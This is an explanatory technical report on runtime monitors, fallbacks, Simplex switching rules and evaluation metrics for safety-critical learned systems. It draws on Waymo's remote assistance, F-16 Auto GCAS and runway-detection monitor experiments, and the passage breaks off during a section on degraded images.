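# Runtime monitors, fallbacks and rollback in safety-critical learned systems, and when to redesign them

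## What monitors, fallbacks and rollback do

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, seriously damage property or cause similar harm. Many such systems now contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds traffic lights in camera images. Engineers don't write the rules a learned component follows and can't test it on every scene it will meet, so they surround it with protections. A *runtime monitor* watches the system during operation and raises an alarm when it detects signs that the system is unsafe or unreliable. A *fallback* takes over when the main system stops or can no longer be trusted; it can be a simpler controller, a safe stop, a weaker model or a person. *Rollback* returns a system, its software version or its data to an earlier state.

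Monitors and fallbacks predate the current interest in neural networks. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement as a monitor and a backup controller around a main controller that nobody can fully verify. That main controller can be a human pilot. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), it is a learned controller. The pattern is also used outside vehicles. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes safeguards in which separate AI classifiers flag requests on topics such as cybersecurity and biology. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers in place of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice of the change.

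### A traffic light without power

A driverless car at a dark traffic light uses most of these parts. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has described its procedure in some detail, partly because a regulator and a US senator questioned the company.

Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that its driving software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes a turn. In most cases the car does this and drives on without anyone at the company getting involved.

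When the software's reading of the scene is too uncertain for that, it sends a request to Remote Assistance, a pool of Waymo staff who answer questions from the fleet, to confirm that crossing is safe and appropriate. In its December 2025 post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo calls this a confirmation check and says it introduced the check as a precaution during early deployment. In this report's terms, the test that finds the reading too uncertain is a runtime monitor, and the request is its alarm.

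A staff member, whom Waymo calls an agent, picks up the request. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent can see live images from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected around the car, and can rewind the recording to see what led to the situation. The car sends the agent a question, such as which lane a row of cones closes at a construction site, and the agent answers it. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

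The software keeps processing new camera images during those seconds. The uncertainty often clears up because a truck has moved or another driver has gone through, and Waymo told the senator that the software settles the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. If the uncertainty at a dark signal remains, the car stays where it is until an answer arrives. The software then compares the answer with the current scene, and the car either crosses or remains stopped. If the connection to the staff fails, the software looks for a place to pull over. A car that cannot get going again waits for a roadside crew to collect it.

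This example involves two fallbacks with different requirements. Standing still requires working brakes and an acceptable place to stop, while getting help from the agent requires a network link and an available agent.

The procedure also divides *authority*, the range of actions a person or machine may take without another's agreement. At the dark signal, the software waits for confirmation when its reading is uncertain. The agent cannot steer or brake, and the software can reject the agent's suggestions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the staff do not watch cars continuously and only respond to requests from the software. Other companies divide authority differently. Tesla's remote staff, for example, can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

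The power to discard bad advice helps only when the software can recognise the advice as bad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points to a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an agent and then passed a school bus whose stop sign was out. Zheng and colleagues distinguish authority from capability. They argue that even a very capable learned controller should be able to act on the physical world only while the conditions that justify trusting it continue to hold.

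Some of those conditions belong to the *operating domain*, the conditions a system is meant to work in, such as road types, weather and speed. Dark signals fall inside Waymo's operating domain, since the software has a rule for them. A company or a regulator can also narrow the domain without changing the software. In November 2026 a California regulator barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and the company then stopped freeway driving across the United States while it worked on a remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

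### Near neighbours

A runtime monitor and a pre-release test are easy to confuse because both can check the same property. Waymo designed its software to refuse a suggested path that is unsafe in current conditions, and it told Senator Markey in a letter that it validates this behavior in every software release cycle. That validation is a test, finished before the new version reaches the street. The letter also describes a runtime check, in which a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride through it.

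Testers usually know the right answer and can compare the system's output with it. A monitor has to assess the system quickly and without that answer, using only what the system makes visible. But it runs in the situations that actually occur, including ones that no one thought to test. Testing and monitoring can also support each other. Zheng and colleagues propose using test results to set a monitor's alarm threshold, but warn that the threshold is an empirical estimate without guarantees. They also note that some properties engineers can verify at design time cannot be monitored at runtime, because they depend on future behaviour or take too long to compute.

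The clearest definitions of *retry* and *fallback* come from ordinary software services without learned components. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, defines a retry as performing the failed activity again, immediately or after a delay, and a fallback as using a different mechanism. For example, a program retries when it repeats a failed database query, and falls back when it reads an old stored copy of the data instead.

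At the traffic light, running the same detector on the next camera image is a retry, and sending the question to a person is a fallback. The retry has a fair chance of success because the scene changes between images. If the cause were a gap in the training data, such as a type of signal the network never saw, a hundred more images of that signal might well give the same uncertain result. Because a retry leaves the design unchanged, it is harmless after a temporary problem but wastes time, or worse, if the cause is built in.

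A safe stop changes what the car is doing now, while a rollback changes which version of the software or data the system runs on. Suppose a new release made Waymo's cars far more hesitant at dark signals than the previous release did. Waymo could roll back by reinstalling the earlier version across the fleet, but a car already standing in an intersection would still have to drive out or be towed. A safe stop would leave the faulty version in place, so the same hesitation could happen at the next signal.

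The last pair, patch and redesign, is the hardest to separate. A *patch* corrects particular behaviour without changing the system's structure. A *redesign* changes which parts exist, what each may do, or what each depends on. One of Waymo's recalls of November 2026 is a clear example of a patch. A car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The remedy was a software update to improve the response to manual traffic control, which The Straits Times reported as complete on 6 November.

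Waymo's changes to the dark-signal procedure are closer to the border between a patch and a redesign. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests, and an internal alert goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly rise. The marking is a new input, but a car that remains unsure still waits for the same pool of people, so *patch* seems the better word. A redesign would change that dependence, for example by giving an unsure car another safe way out of the intersection that works when nobody answers. Patches are enough for many faults, though, and they are faster and less disruptive than redesigns.

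### Four conditions

A protection of this kind prevents harm only if four things are true together:

- Something or someone notices the trouble.
- The notice comes early enough to act on.
- A safe response exists.
- That response is available at that moment.

These conditions are separate, and a system can meet three of them well and still crash. The following sections test them against proofs, measurements and accidents.

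A failure to notice a problem gives the least sign that anything is wrong. The confirmation check at the dark signal starts only when the software has detected the signal and is unsure about it. If the detector missed the signal entirely, for instance on an unlit street at night, there might be no uncertainty to measure and no request to send. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a pedestrian missing from the software's internal picture of the scene. All the later reasoning can be formally correct about that picture and still be wrong about the street. A monitor that relies on the same picture will miss the pedestrian too.

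How early a monitor must raise the alarm depends partly on the physics of the system. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. A monitor that only looks for collisions would find nothing wrong, but no response can now prevent the crash. A car with speed *v* and strongest braking *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 100 miles per hour, about 45 metres per second, and with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is roughly 125 metres. Half a second of delay in the monitor adds another 22 metres. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states in which no harm has happened from the smaller set of states from which the system can still avoid harm. The alarm has to come before the system leaves the smaller set, and some systems come with a mathematical proof that it will.

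Whether a safe response exists depends on the machine and the place. A ground vehicle can stop in a safe place. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling in a clear area as the equivalent for a fixed-wing aeroplane, which cannot stop in the air. Robotaxi companies use the term "minimal risk condition", which typically means pulling over to the side of the road. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that this assumes the car can reach the roadside without the guidance it was requesting. The objection has some force at an intersection, where the car may be unable to reach a kerb. Stopping there keeps the passengers out of a collision but blocks other traffic, which could include a fire engine.

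Availability can fail even when the other three conditions hold. A competent agent who could answer a car's request in seconds may be busy with other requests. Staff can handle only so many at once, a limit called *fallback capacity*, and a single cause can make a large part of a fleet send reasonable requests together, as happened in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Waymo runs four assistance centres and moves work to another when one goes down, but this adds no agents when every centre is working and requests still arrive faster than people can answer them.

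## Switching to a fallback that has been proved safe

For some machines, engineers can prove that the alarm will come in time and that the response will work. Such proofs usually rely on the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Its main controller does the normal work and can be as complicated as its builders like, because nobody has to verify it. A simple, verified controller serves as the fallback. A decision module, also verified, chooses at short intervals which controller's command reaches the brakes, motors or control surfaces.

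Using a fallback that has been proved safe saves a lot of work when the main controller is a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they replace or retrain that controller.

### The switching rule

The proof depends on the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can still avoid harm. This set is specific to each fallback. For example, a car with strong brakes can recover from states in which a car with weak brakes can't. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) define the recoverable set as the largest set of states such that none is harmful and one step of the fallback from any of them leads to another state in the set.

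Before sending each command, the decision module computes the state that the main controller's command would put the system in by the next decision. If that state is recoverable, the module sends the command. If not, it sends the fallback's command instead.

The argument that this preserves safety is by induction. Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. If the module passes the main controller's command, the next state is recoverable because the module checked that it would be. If the module uses the fallback, the next state is recoverable by the definition of a recoverable state. The same reasoning applies at every later decision, so the system always stays in a recoverable state. No recoverable state is harmful, so no harm occurs. The argument holds however bad the main controller is, even if it outputs random numbers.

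For example, a car might be travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the module decides every 0.1 seconds, and the main controller can accelerate at no more than 2 metres per second squared. Stopping from 20 metres per second takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. The module must switch before only 40 metres remain, because the main controller otherwise keeps control until the next decision and, in the worst case, accelerates the whole time. The car would then cover 2.0 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second, and would need another 40.8 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch to the fallback if less than about 42.8 metres is free when it decides.

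With free distance *d*, speed *v*, worst acceleration *a*, braking *b* and decision period *T*, the rule is to switch when

*d* < *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*).

With one decision per second instead of ten, the threshold rises from 42.8 to 69.4 metres. A module can lower the threshold slightly by simulating the command that the main controller proposes, rather than assuming the worst one. If the controller proposes holding a constant speed, 42.0 metres is enough.

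The formula is this short because the car has only a position and a speed. For an aircraft with a dozen or more interacting variables, engineers often can't compute the recoverable set in advance, or they get a version so much smaller than the true set that the module would intervene needlessly. Hobbs and colleagues describe instead simulating the fallback during operation and checking that its path ends somewhere already known to be safe. Small errors in the model matter more the further ahead the simulation has to run.

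### Checking plans instead of proving the fallback

A verified fallback can be hard to build, and some of the best candidates, such as neural networks, are the hardest to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) instead use a fallback planner that doesn't have to be verified and may be wrong. At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the planner adds a sequence of further commands meant to bring the system to safety. The decision module simulates the combined plan. If the system stays safe throughout and ends in a state from which it can remain safe forever, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the plan it stored earlier.

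The induction is now over plans. The module must start with a safe plan, which can be to stay put for robots that are standing still, or to fly in separate circles for aircraft. It then replaces its plan only with another safe one, so it always holds a plan that is safe from the current state.

This proof would also hold for a useless module that rejected every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem. The main controller stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves a way to safety, the planner always finds one, and the module accepts every safe plan.

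They tested the design on simulated robots that had to cross a circle to the opposite side, and deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the planner once produced paths that crossed. The module rejected that plan, and the stored one brought all seven robots out safely. With twelve robots, the module overrode the main controller ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7.

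The second case used a detailed simulation of F-16 fighters flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback planner was a set of neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu was designed for two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues extended it to larger groups. They ran the networks alone and then inside Black-Box Simplex with a required separation of 1,500 feet.

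| Simulated F-16s | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

Both four-aircraft runs were safe, but the one with the smaller separation was better, because in the other run the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off their routes than necessary.

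The margins in the other runs are very thin, half a foot with 15 aircraft. That is acceptable in a simulation, where the decision module predicts the aircraft's motion with the same equations the simulation uses to generate it, but real aircraft would need a buffer.

This variant needs a lot of computation. On a laptop, the program simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the module had to decide every two seconds. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in those two seconds, while the aircraft start almost a minute from the centre. Running out of time isn't dangerous, because the stored plan takes over, but it would often take over from the main controller. Faster code or more processors would make this happen less often.

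### Handing control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback in the original Simplex design stays in control permanently once it has taken over. A rover that brakes for an obstacle therefore remains safe but cannot finish its trip. If the main controller instead regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may head straight back to the boundary, and the two controllers may alternate many times a second.

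Neural Simplex, the design of Phan and colleagues, uses a stricter condition for returning control to the neural network than for switching to the fallback. In one version, the decision module simulates the neural network for some number of steps and hands back control only if no new switch would occur in that time. In a simpler version, it waits until the system is a set distance from the switching boundary.

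The design also retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The network continues to propose commands, but they are not executed. A simulation predicts where each command would have led, and the training procedure penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set.

Phan and colleagues found that the choice of training example matters a great deal when they trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum. In one arrangement, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable command and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network's own unrecoverable command went into the training data with a large penalty. After a million time steps of training, they tested the networks from 1,000 random starting positions. Networks trained the first way produced an unrecoverable command in every trial, and those trained the second way produced none. This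 was initial training on a small problem, so it isn't direct evidence about retraining in service. It does suggest that a network can keep making mistakes if it learns only from the fallback's corrections.

Neural Simplex can retrain the main controller after release, so the tests that engineers ran before release may no longer apply to the network in use. The safety proof still holds because the module checks every command, but the retrained network is not guaranteed to do its job as well as the old one. The method also needs access to the network's internals, which a company that buys its controller from a supplier may not have.

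### Adjusting a command

Switching to the fallback is abrupt. In the car example, the passengers feel no braking at 43 metres and full braking a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that instead change the main controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe.

For the car, define the safety margin *h* as the free distance minus the stopping distance, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). The filter allows any command under which the margin shrinks no faster than a chosen multiple of the margin itself. Suppose the designer chooses a multiple of one per second, so that a margin of 20 metres may shrink by at most 20 metres per second. At 20 metres per second, the filter then works out as follows:

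- With 68 metres free, the car may still accelerate at its full 2 metres per second squared.
- With 60 metres free, it may hold its speed but not accelerate.
- With 50 metres free, it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more.
- With 40 metres free, it must brake at the full 5.

The filter acts gently but begins at 68 metres, whereas the switch would not have intervened until 42.8 metres. A larger multiple makes the filter act later and more sharply.

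The filter also requires more demanding mathematics. It has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step, using derivatives of the physical model, and its designers must show that at least one permitted command always exists. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a separate backup controller in case the filter finds none.

### Auto GCAS

The best-known deployed system of this kind has no learned component. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects F-16 pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 percent of all F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). They can happen when pilots lose consciousness in hard turns, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long.

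The pilot is the unverified main controller. The system continuously predicts the path a recovery would take and compares it with a digital terrain map. When that path would enter the terrain or a buffer above it, the system rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

In three cases where pilots passed out, the fallback, Auto GCAS, had to cover only a few seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe one from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science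 that in the other two cases, over a Nevada test range, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL article, Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same numbers as a minimum when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system.

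These are counts of successes, and they can't give a success rate without the number of crashes that happened with the system switched on. AFRL says the system can prevent 98 percent of such deaths, which is a claim about its capability and not a count from service. Still, the individual cases are persuasive, because when a pilot is unconscious in a steep dive with seconds left, there is little doubt that the system saved the aircraft.

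### Keeping it from acting too often

Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that repeatedly took control from them would be dangerous as well as annoying. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues admit that this order looks odd for a collision-avoidance system, but report that it was critical to the system's acceptance. During development, one pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection.

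The designers needed to know when an alert pilot would act so that they could decide which activations were a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles and began a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The researchers expressed the timing as "time available", where zero means the manoeuvre would just scrape the ground. They chose 1.5 seconds as the threshold. If the system activates with less time available than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation isn't a nuisance.

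Auto GCAS therefore has a window of about a second and a half in which to act without being too early or too late. Using a single fixed manoeuvre makes it easier to act within that window, because engineers can verify the manoeuvre in advance and the computer can predict it quickly. The manoeuvre also resembles what pilots learn in training, which helped them trust it.

Rules also keep the system from activating during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, interrupt a recovery, or turn the whole system off. Each of these reduces unwanted activations but also gives up some protection.

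The US Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### What the proof assumes

The induction covers the states and commands in the decision module's model. It applies to a real car or aircraft only if four premises hold: a safe state is reachable, the physical model is right, the fallback works, and the module measures the state correctly.

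**A safe state is reachable.** The safe state can be a stop, a circling pattern or an orbit that keeps a spacecraft clear of others. It is safe only against the dangers included in the model. For example, a car may brake in time to avoid an obstacle but be hit from behind by a lorry that the calculation left out. Responses to different dangers can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If separate modules guard against the two dangers, the system may avoid the ground first and cross the airspace boundary in the process. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes more money and time.

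The proof assumes that the physical model is right. Suppose the road is wet and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead of 5. If the module switches at the last permitted moment, after the worst-case acceleration, the car has 40.8 metres left but needs 51 to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, or 32 km/h, even though the proof was valid for a dry road. Designing for a wet road raises the threshold to 53 metres, which makes the car brake earlier than necessary on dry roads.

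The general remedy is to consider every path that the uncertainty allows, instead of a single predicted path, and require all of them to be safe. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots with small errors in position and speed, or small disturbances at each step. The check took about two milliseconds or less on a laptop, so it is practical for a system of that size. The hard part is knowing how large the uncertainty is, because the guarantee holds only while the uncertainty stays within the assumed limit.

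**The fallback works.** Black-Box Simplex tolerates a planner that produces bad plans, but it still needs working brakes or control surfaces to carry out the good ones. A fallback can also fail along with the main system if they share a part. After a Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS crashed in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor cautioned against blaming the system's absence, because Auto GCAS uses data from the aircraft's mission computer and couldn't have acted if that computer had failed (NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026)).

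**The module measures the state correctly.** Auto GCAS is in a fairly good position here because the ground doesn't move, engineers mapped it beforehand, and the aircraft finds its own position with GPS and inertial sensors. When those fail, the failure is often recognisable as a missing signal or an impossible value. Hobbs and colleagues describe one failure the designers had to rule out, in which a faulty navigation unit leads the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Integrity checks look for failures like this, and Auto GCAS does not activate if they find one in a supporting subsystem.

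A learned detector can be wrong even when no part of it has failed. Suppose that, in the car example, it places the obstacle 8 metres too far away. When it reports 42.8 metres, only 34.8 metres are free, and a car braking from 20 metres per second hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. If the detector misses the obstacle altogether, the module never switches to the fallback.

A module designed to allow for the 8-metre error could subtract 8 metres from every reading. It couldn't allow for a missed pedestrian this way, because there is no reading to adjust. The robot experiments of Mehmood and colleagues covered only errors in readings.

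In their 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose addressing the problem by having the detector report more than a bare label such as "pedestrian". It would also report the evidence for the label, how long and over what area the label holds, how uncertain it is, and the conditions in which the detector is reliable. When those conditions fail or the uncertainty grows too large, the detector would report "unknown" or a degraded status. The monitor in a Simplex layer would then use these reports to trigger the verified controller.

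For the size of the error, they point to statistical bounds that vary with the situation. These come from conformal prediction, which takes a detector's errors on examples kept out of its training and calculates a range that should contain the true value in, say, 99 percent of cases. This weakens the proof's conclusion, because the induction needs the measurement to be within its limits at every step, and a 99 percent bound allows one reading in a hundred to fall outside them. At ten decisions per second, that is one every ten seconds on average. After an isolated bad reading, the car travels only about two metres before the next decision, which a modest buffer can absorb. If the detector is wrong about the same object for three seconds, the car travels 60 metres. The bound also depends on the new scenes resembling the ones used to calculate it.

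An "unknown" report is useful if the module treats the uncertain stretch of road as occupied and slows the car, but the detector, or something monitoring it, must first recognise the problem. Grosvenor and colleagues at MSBAI, which builds the GURU system, argue that a learned model's confidence can't serve as the safety check. They say the model can be wrong with high confidence in conditions it wasn't trained on, and its confidence estimate has the same blind spots as its output. They give the final decision to an independent reference, usually a validated physical simulation.

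That works well for their main applications, such as airflow and satellite orbits, where trusted equations exist. No equation can determine whether someone is standing behind a parked van, so a car's independent check has to come from another sensor or detector. The value of that check depends on how often it catches errors made by the first sensor or detector.

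## How well monitors detect the errors of learned components

A proved switching rule can't make up for a pedestrian the detector missed, so something else has to detect the mistake. Researchers have proposed many monitors for this and usually test them on recorded or simulated images, where they know the right answer and can count the errors a monitor catches.

### Three kinds of monitor

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three kinds of monitor for a camera system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks the flight conditions, another checks the image, and the third checks the neural network that processes the image.

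The domain monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside the operating domain by comparing six numbers for its position and attitude (its tilt and heading) with fixed limits. It doesn't use the image. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll more than 10 degrees to either side. Engineers can read and verify rules like these, which helps with certification. But the rules only cover conditions that someone can write down and a sensor can measure. The operating domain in this experiment also required clear daylight without fog or rain, which the monitor couldn't check because the images came without weather data.

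The input monitor checks whether an image resembles the training images. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges. For each property, the researchers fitted a curve to the values in the training images and treated the extremes as out of range. The monitor raises an alarm if any of a new image's four values is out of range.

The model monitor checks for signs that the network is wrong about a particular image, so it can run only after the network has processed that image. Each time the network detects a runway, one of its last layers produces a list of numbers. The researchers collected these lists for the correct detections in the training set, grouped similar lists, and drew the smallest box that contained each group. A box has one dimension for each number in a list, so lists of two numbers would give a rectangle. The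 monitor raises an alarm when the numbers for a new detection fall outside every box.

Other model monitors use the network's confidence score, disagreement between several networks, or implausible results, such as an object that disappears from one image to the next.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Input monitors rely on networks' tendency to do well on images like those in their training data and worse on others. For years, much of the research on monitors measured how well they recognised unfamiliar images. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argued that this was the wrong thing to measure, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

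In one experiment, researchers tested a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. It classified 93.7 percent of the original test pictures correctly, and still classified 80.4 percent correctly after the researchers doubled the brightness of the pictures. A monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures as unfamiliar would therefore discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The network also misclassified 6.3 percent of the original test pictures and 127 of the 50,000 pictures it had trained on. A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar pictures has no basis for flagging these mistakes.

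Guérin and colleagues then asked how many of a network's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They could simulate one because they had assembled the test sets and knew which images were unfamiliar. The detector has the best chance when the unfamiliar images show objects from classes the network never learned, because the network's answer is then always wrong. In most of these experiments it still missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to cause errors. The percentages depend on how many unfamiliar images are in the test set, but the detector misses the errors on familiar images whatever that number is.

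Guérin and colleagues called the inputs that a network gets right its "model scope", and proposed judging every monitor by how well it detects inputs outside that scope. A few earlier researchers had already tested monitors against the network's actual errors, but the 2022 paper named the practice and showed that changing what monitors are tested on detecting can change which one looks best.

Guérin and colleagues used the name for a way of testing any monitor, but Dario and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, later used it for a type of monitor that reads the network's internal activity or output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a monitor that checks whether the network has found enough of the features that matter for its task. The paper splits the activity of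 a runway network into 512 recurring patterns and separates those that track the runway's geometry from those that track style, such as haze and colour. The monitor uses 34 of the patterns, most of them geometric.

The monitor scored an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen bad case a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good case 96 percent of the time. AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms the monitor would raise in flight, which depends on the alarm threshold and on how common bad cases are.

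### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor that rejects everything catches every error, so a useful evaluation has to count what the monitor wrongly rejects as well. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures for this. In their simplest form, each is a share of all the cases in a test:

- *Safety gain* is the share in which the learned component is wrong and the monitor rejects its output.
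- *Residual hazard* is the share in which the component is wrong and the monitor accepts its output.
- *Availability cost* is the share in which the component is right and the monitor rejects its output.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the component's error rate without a monitor. A safety gain of 0.10 is therefore excellent if the component errs in 11 percent of cases but poor if it errs in 50 percent.

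The general definitions use scores instead of counts. Let *S* be the total safety score of everything that happens after an output. Safety gain is the average of *S* with the monitor minus the average without it. It can be negative, because an alarm can lead to a dangerous action. Residual hazard is the average of *S* with a perfect component minus the average with the monitored one. Availability cost is the loss in a separate score for progress on the task.

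Few researchers can calculate those scores, because they would have to predict all the consequences of each output. Most use the simple counts instead. The counts treat all errors as equally dangerous, although missing a pedestrian on the pavement is usually less serious than missing one in the car's path. They also apply only to the component and operating domain tested. Guerin and colleagues warn that the same monitoring method may perform quite differently with another network.

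### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used these measures to test their three monitors. Their images came from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches generated with Google Earth Studio. They kept only the 64 percent of the 12,212 training images that lay inside the operating domain they had defined. They trained a small, fast detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on images of five other runways. The main test set had 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training data.

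The detector had to draw a rectangle around the runway. A result counted as correct only if the area shared by the drawn and true rectangles was at least 70 percent of the area they covered together. This threshold is strict, but landing requires precision. Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels in a runway's corners can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

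First the domain monitor and then the input monitor could reject an image before the detector ran. The model monitor then checked the detector's output on the remaining images. The table gives the results per 1,000 images. Its last column, calculated from the others, is the number of errors one would expect to catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitors | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors missed (residual hazard) | Correct results rejected (availability cost) | Errors caught by chance |
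|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Input | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Model | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors but reduced availability by about 0.3. Each monitor found errors that the others missed, and the gain from using all three was not far below the sum of their separate gains. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other, but conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical systems.

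The result looks weaker when compared with random rejection. The three monitors rejected 408 of every 1,000 images and caught 97 errors, while rejecting 408 at random would have caught 82. The detector was wrong on 18 percent of the images that passed all three monitors, compared with 20 percent without any monitor. The model monitor caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection would, but the domain and input monitors were barely better than random.

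Error detection is a slightly unfair test of the domain monitor, which is meant to keep the system out of conditions it wasn't designed for. The detector was wrong on 22 percent of the images outside the permitted approach path and 20 percent of those inside it, so leaving the path hardly affected this detector's error rate. The loss of availability also includes every correct result outside the path, though the designers never intended to use those results.

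Comparisons with chance are also useful because a high safety gain can come from frequent alarms. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) tested five monitors on driving photographs, including one that raised alarms at random. The random monitor had the highest safety gain, 0.20, because it rejected about 44 percent of the images. Their own monitor, which uses readable rules about weather, time of day and image quality, rejected only 3 percent and had the lowest gain, 0.0175. Its alarms were right somewhat more often, about 55 percent of the time against 46 for the random monitor, but it missed nearly all the errors. The paper's abstract says that the monitor increased safety more than existing ones did, which these figures don't support. Small differences between the monitors mean little, because safety gain and residual hazard should add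 up to the same total for every monitor, and here the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

### Damaged images

In a second test, Dario and colleagues degraded the runway images with brightening, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. They left the position and attitude data unchanged, so the domain monitor could not detect the degradation, and they tested only the other two monitors.

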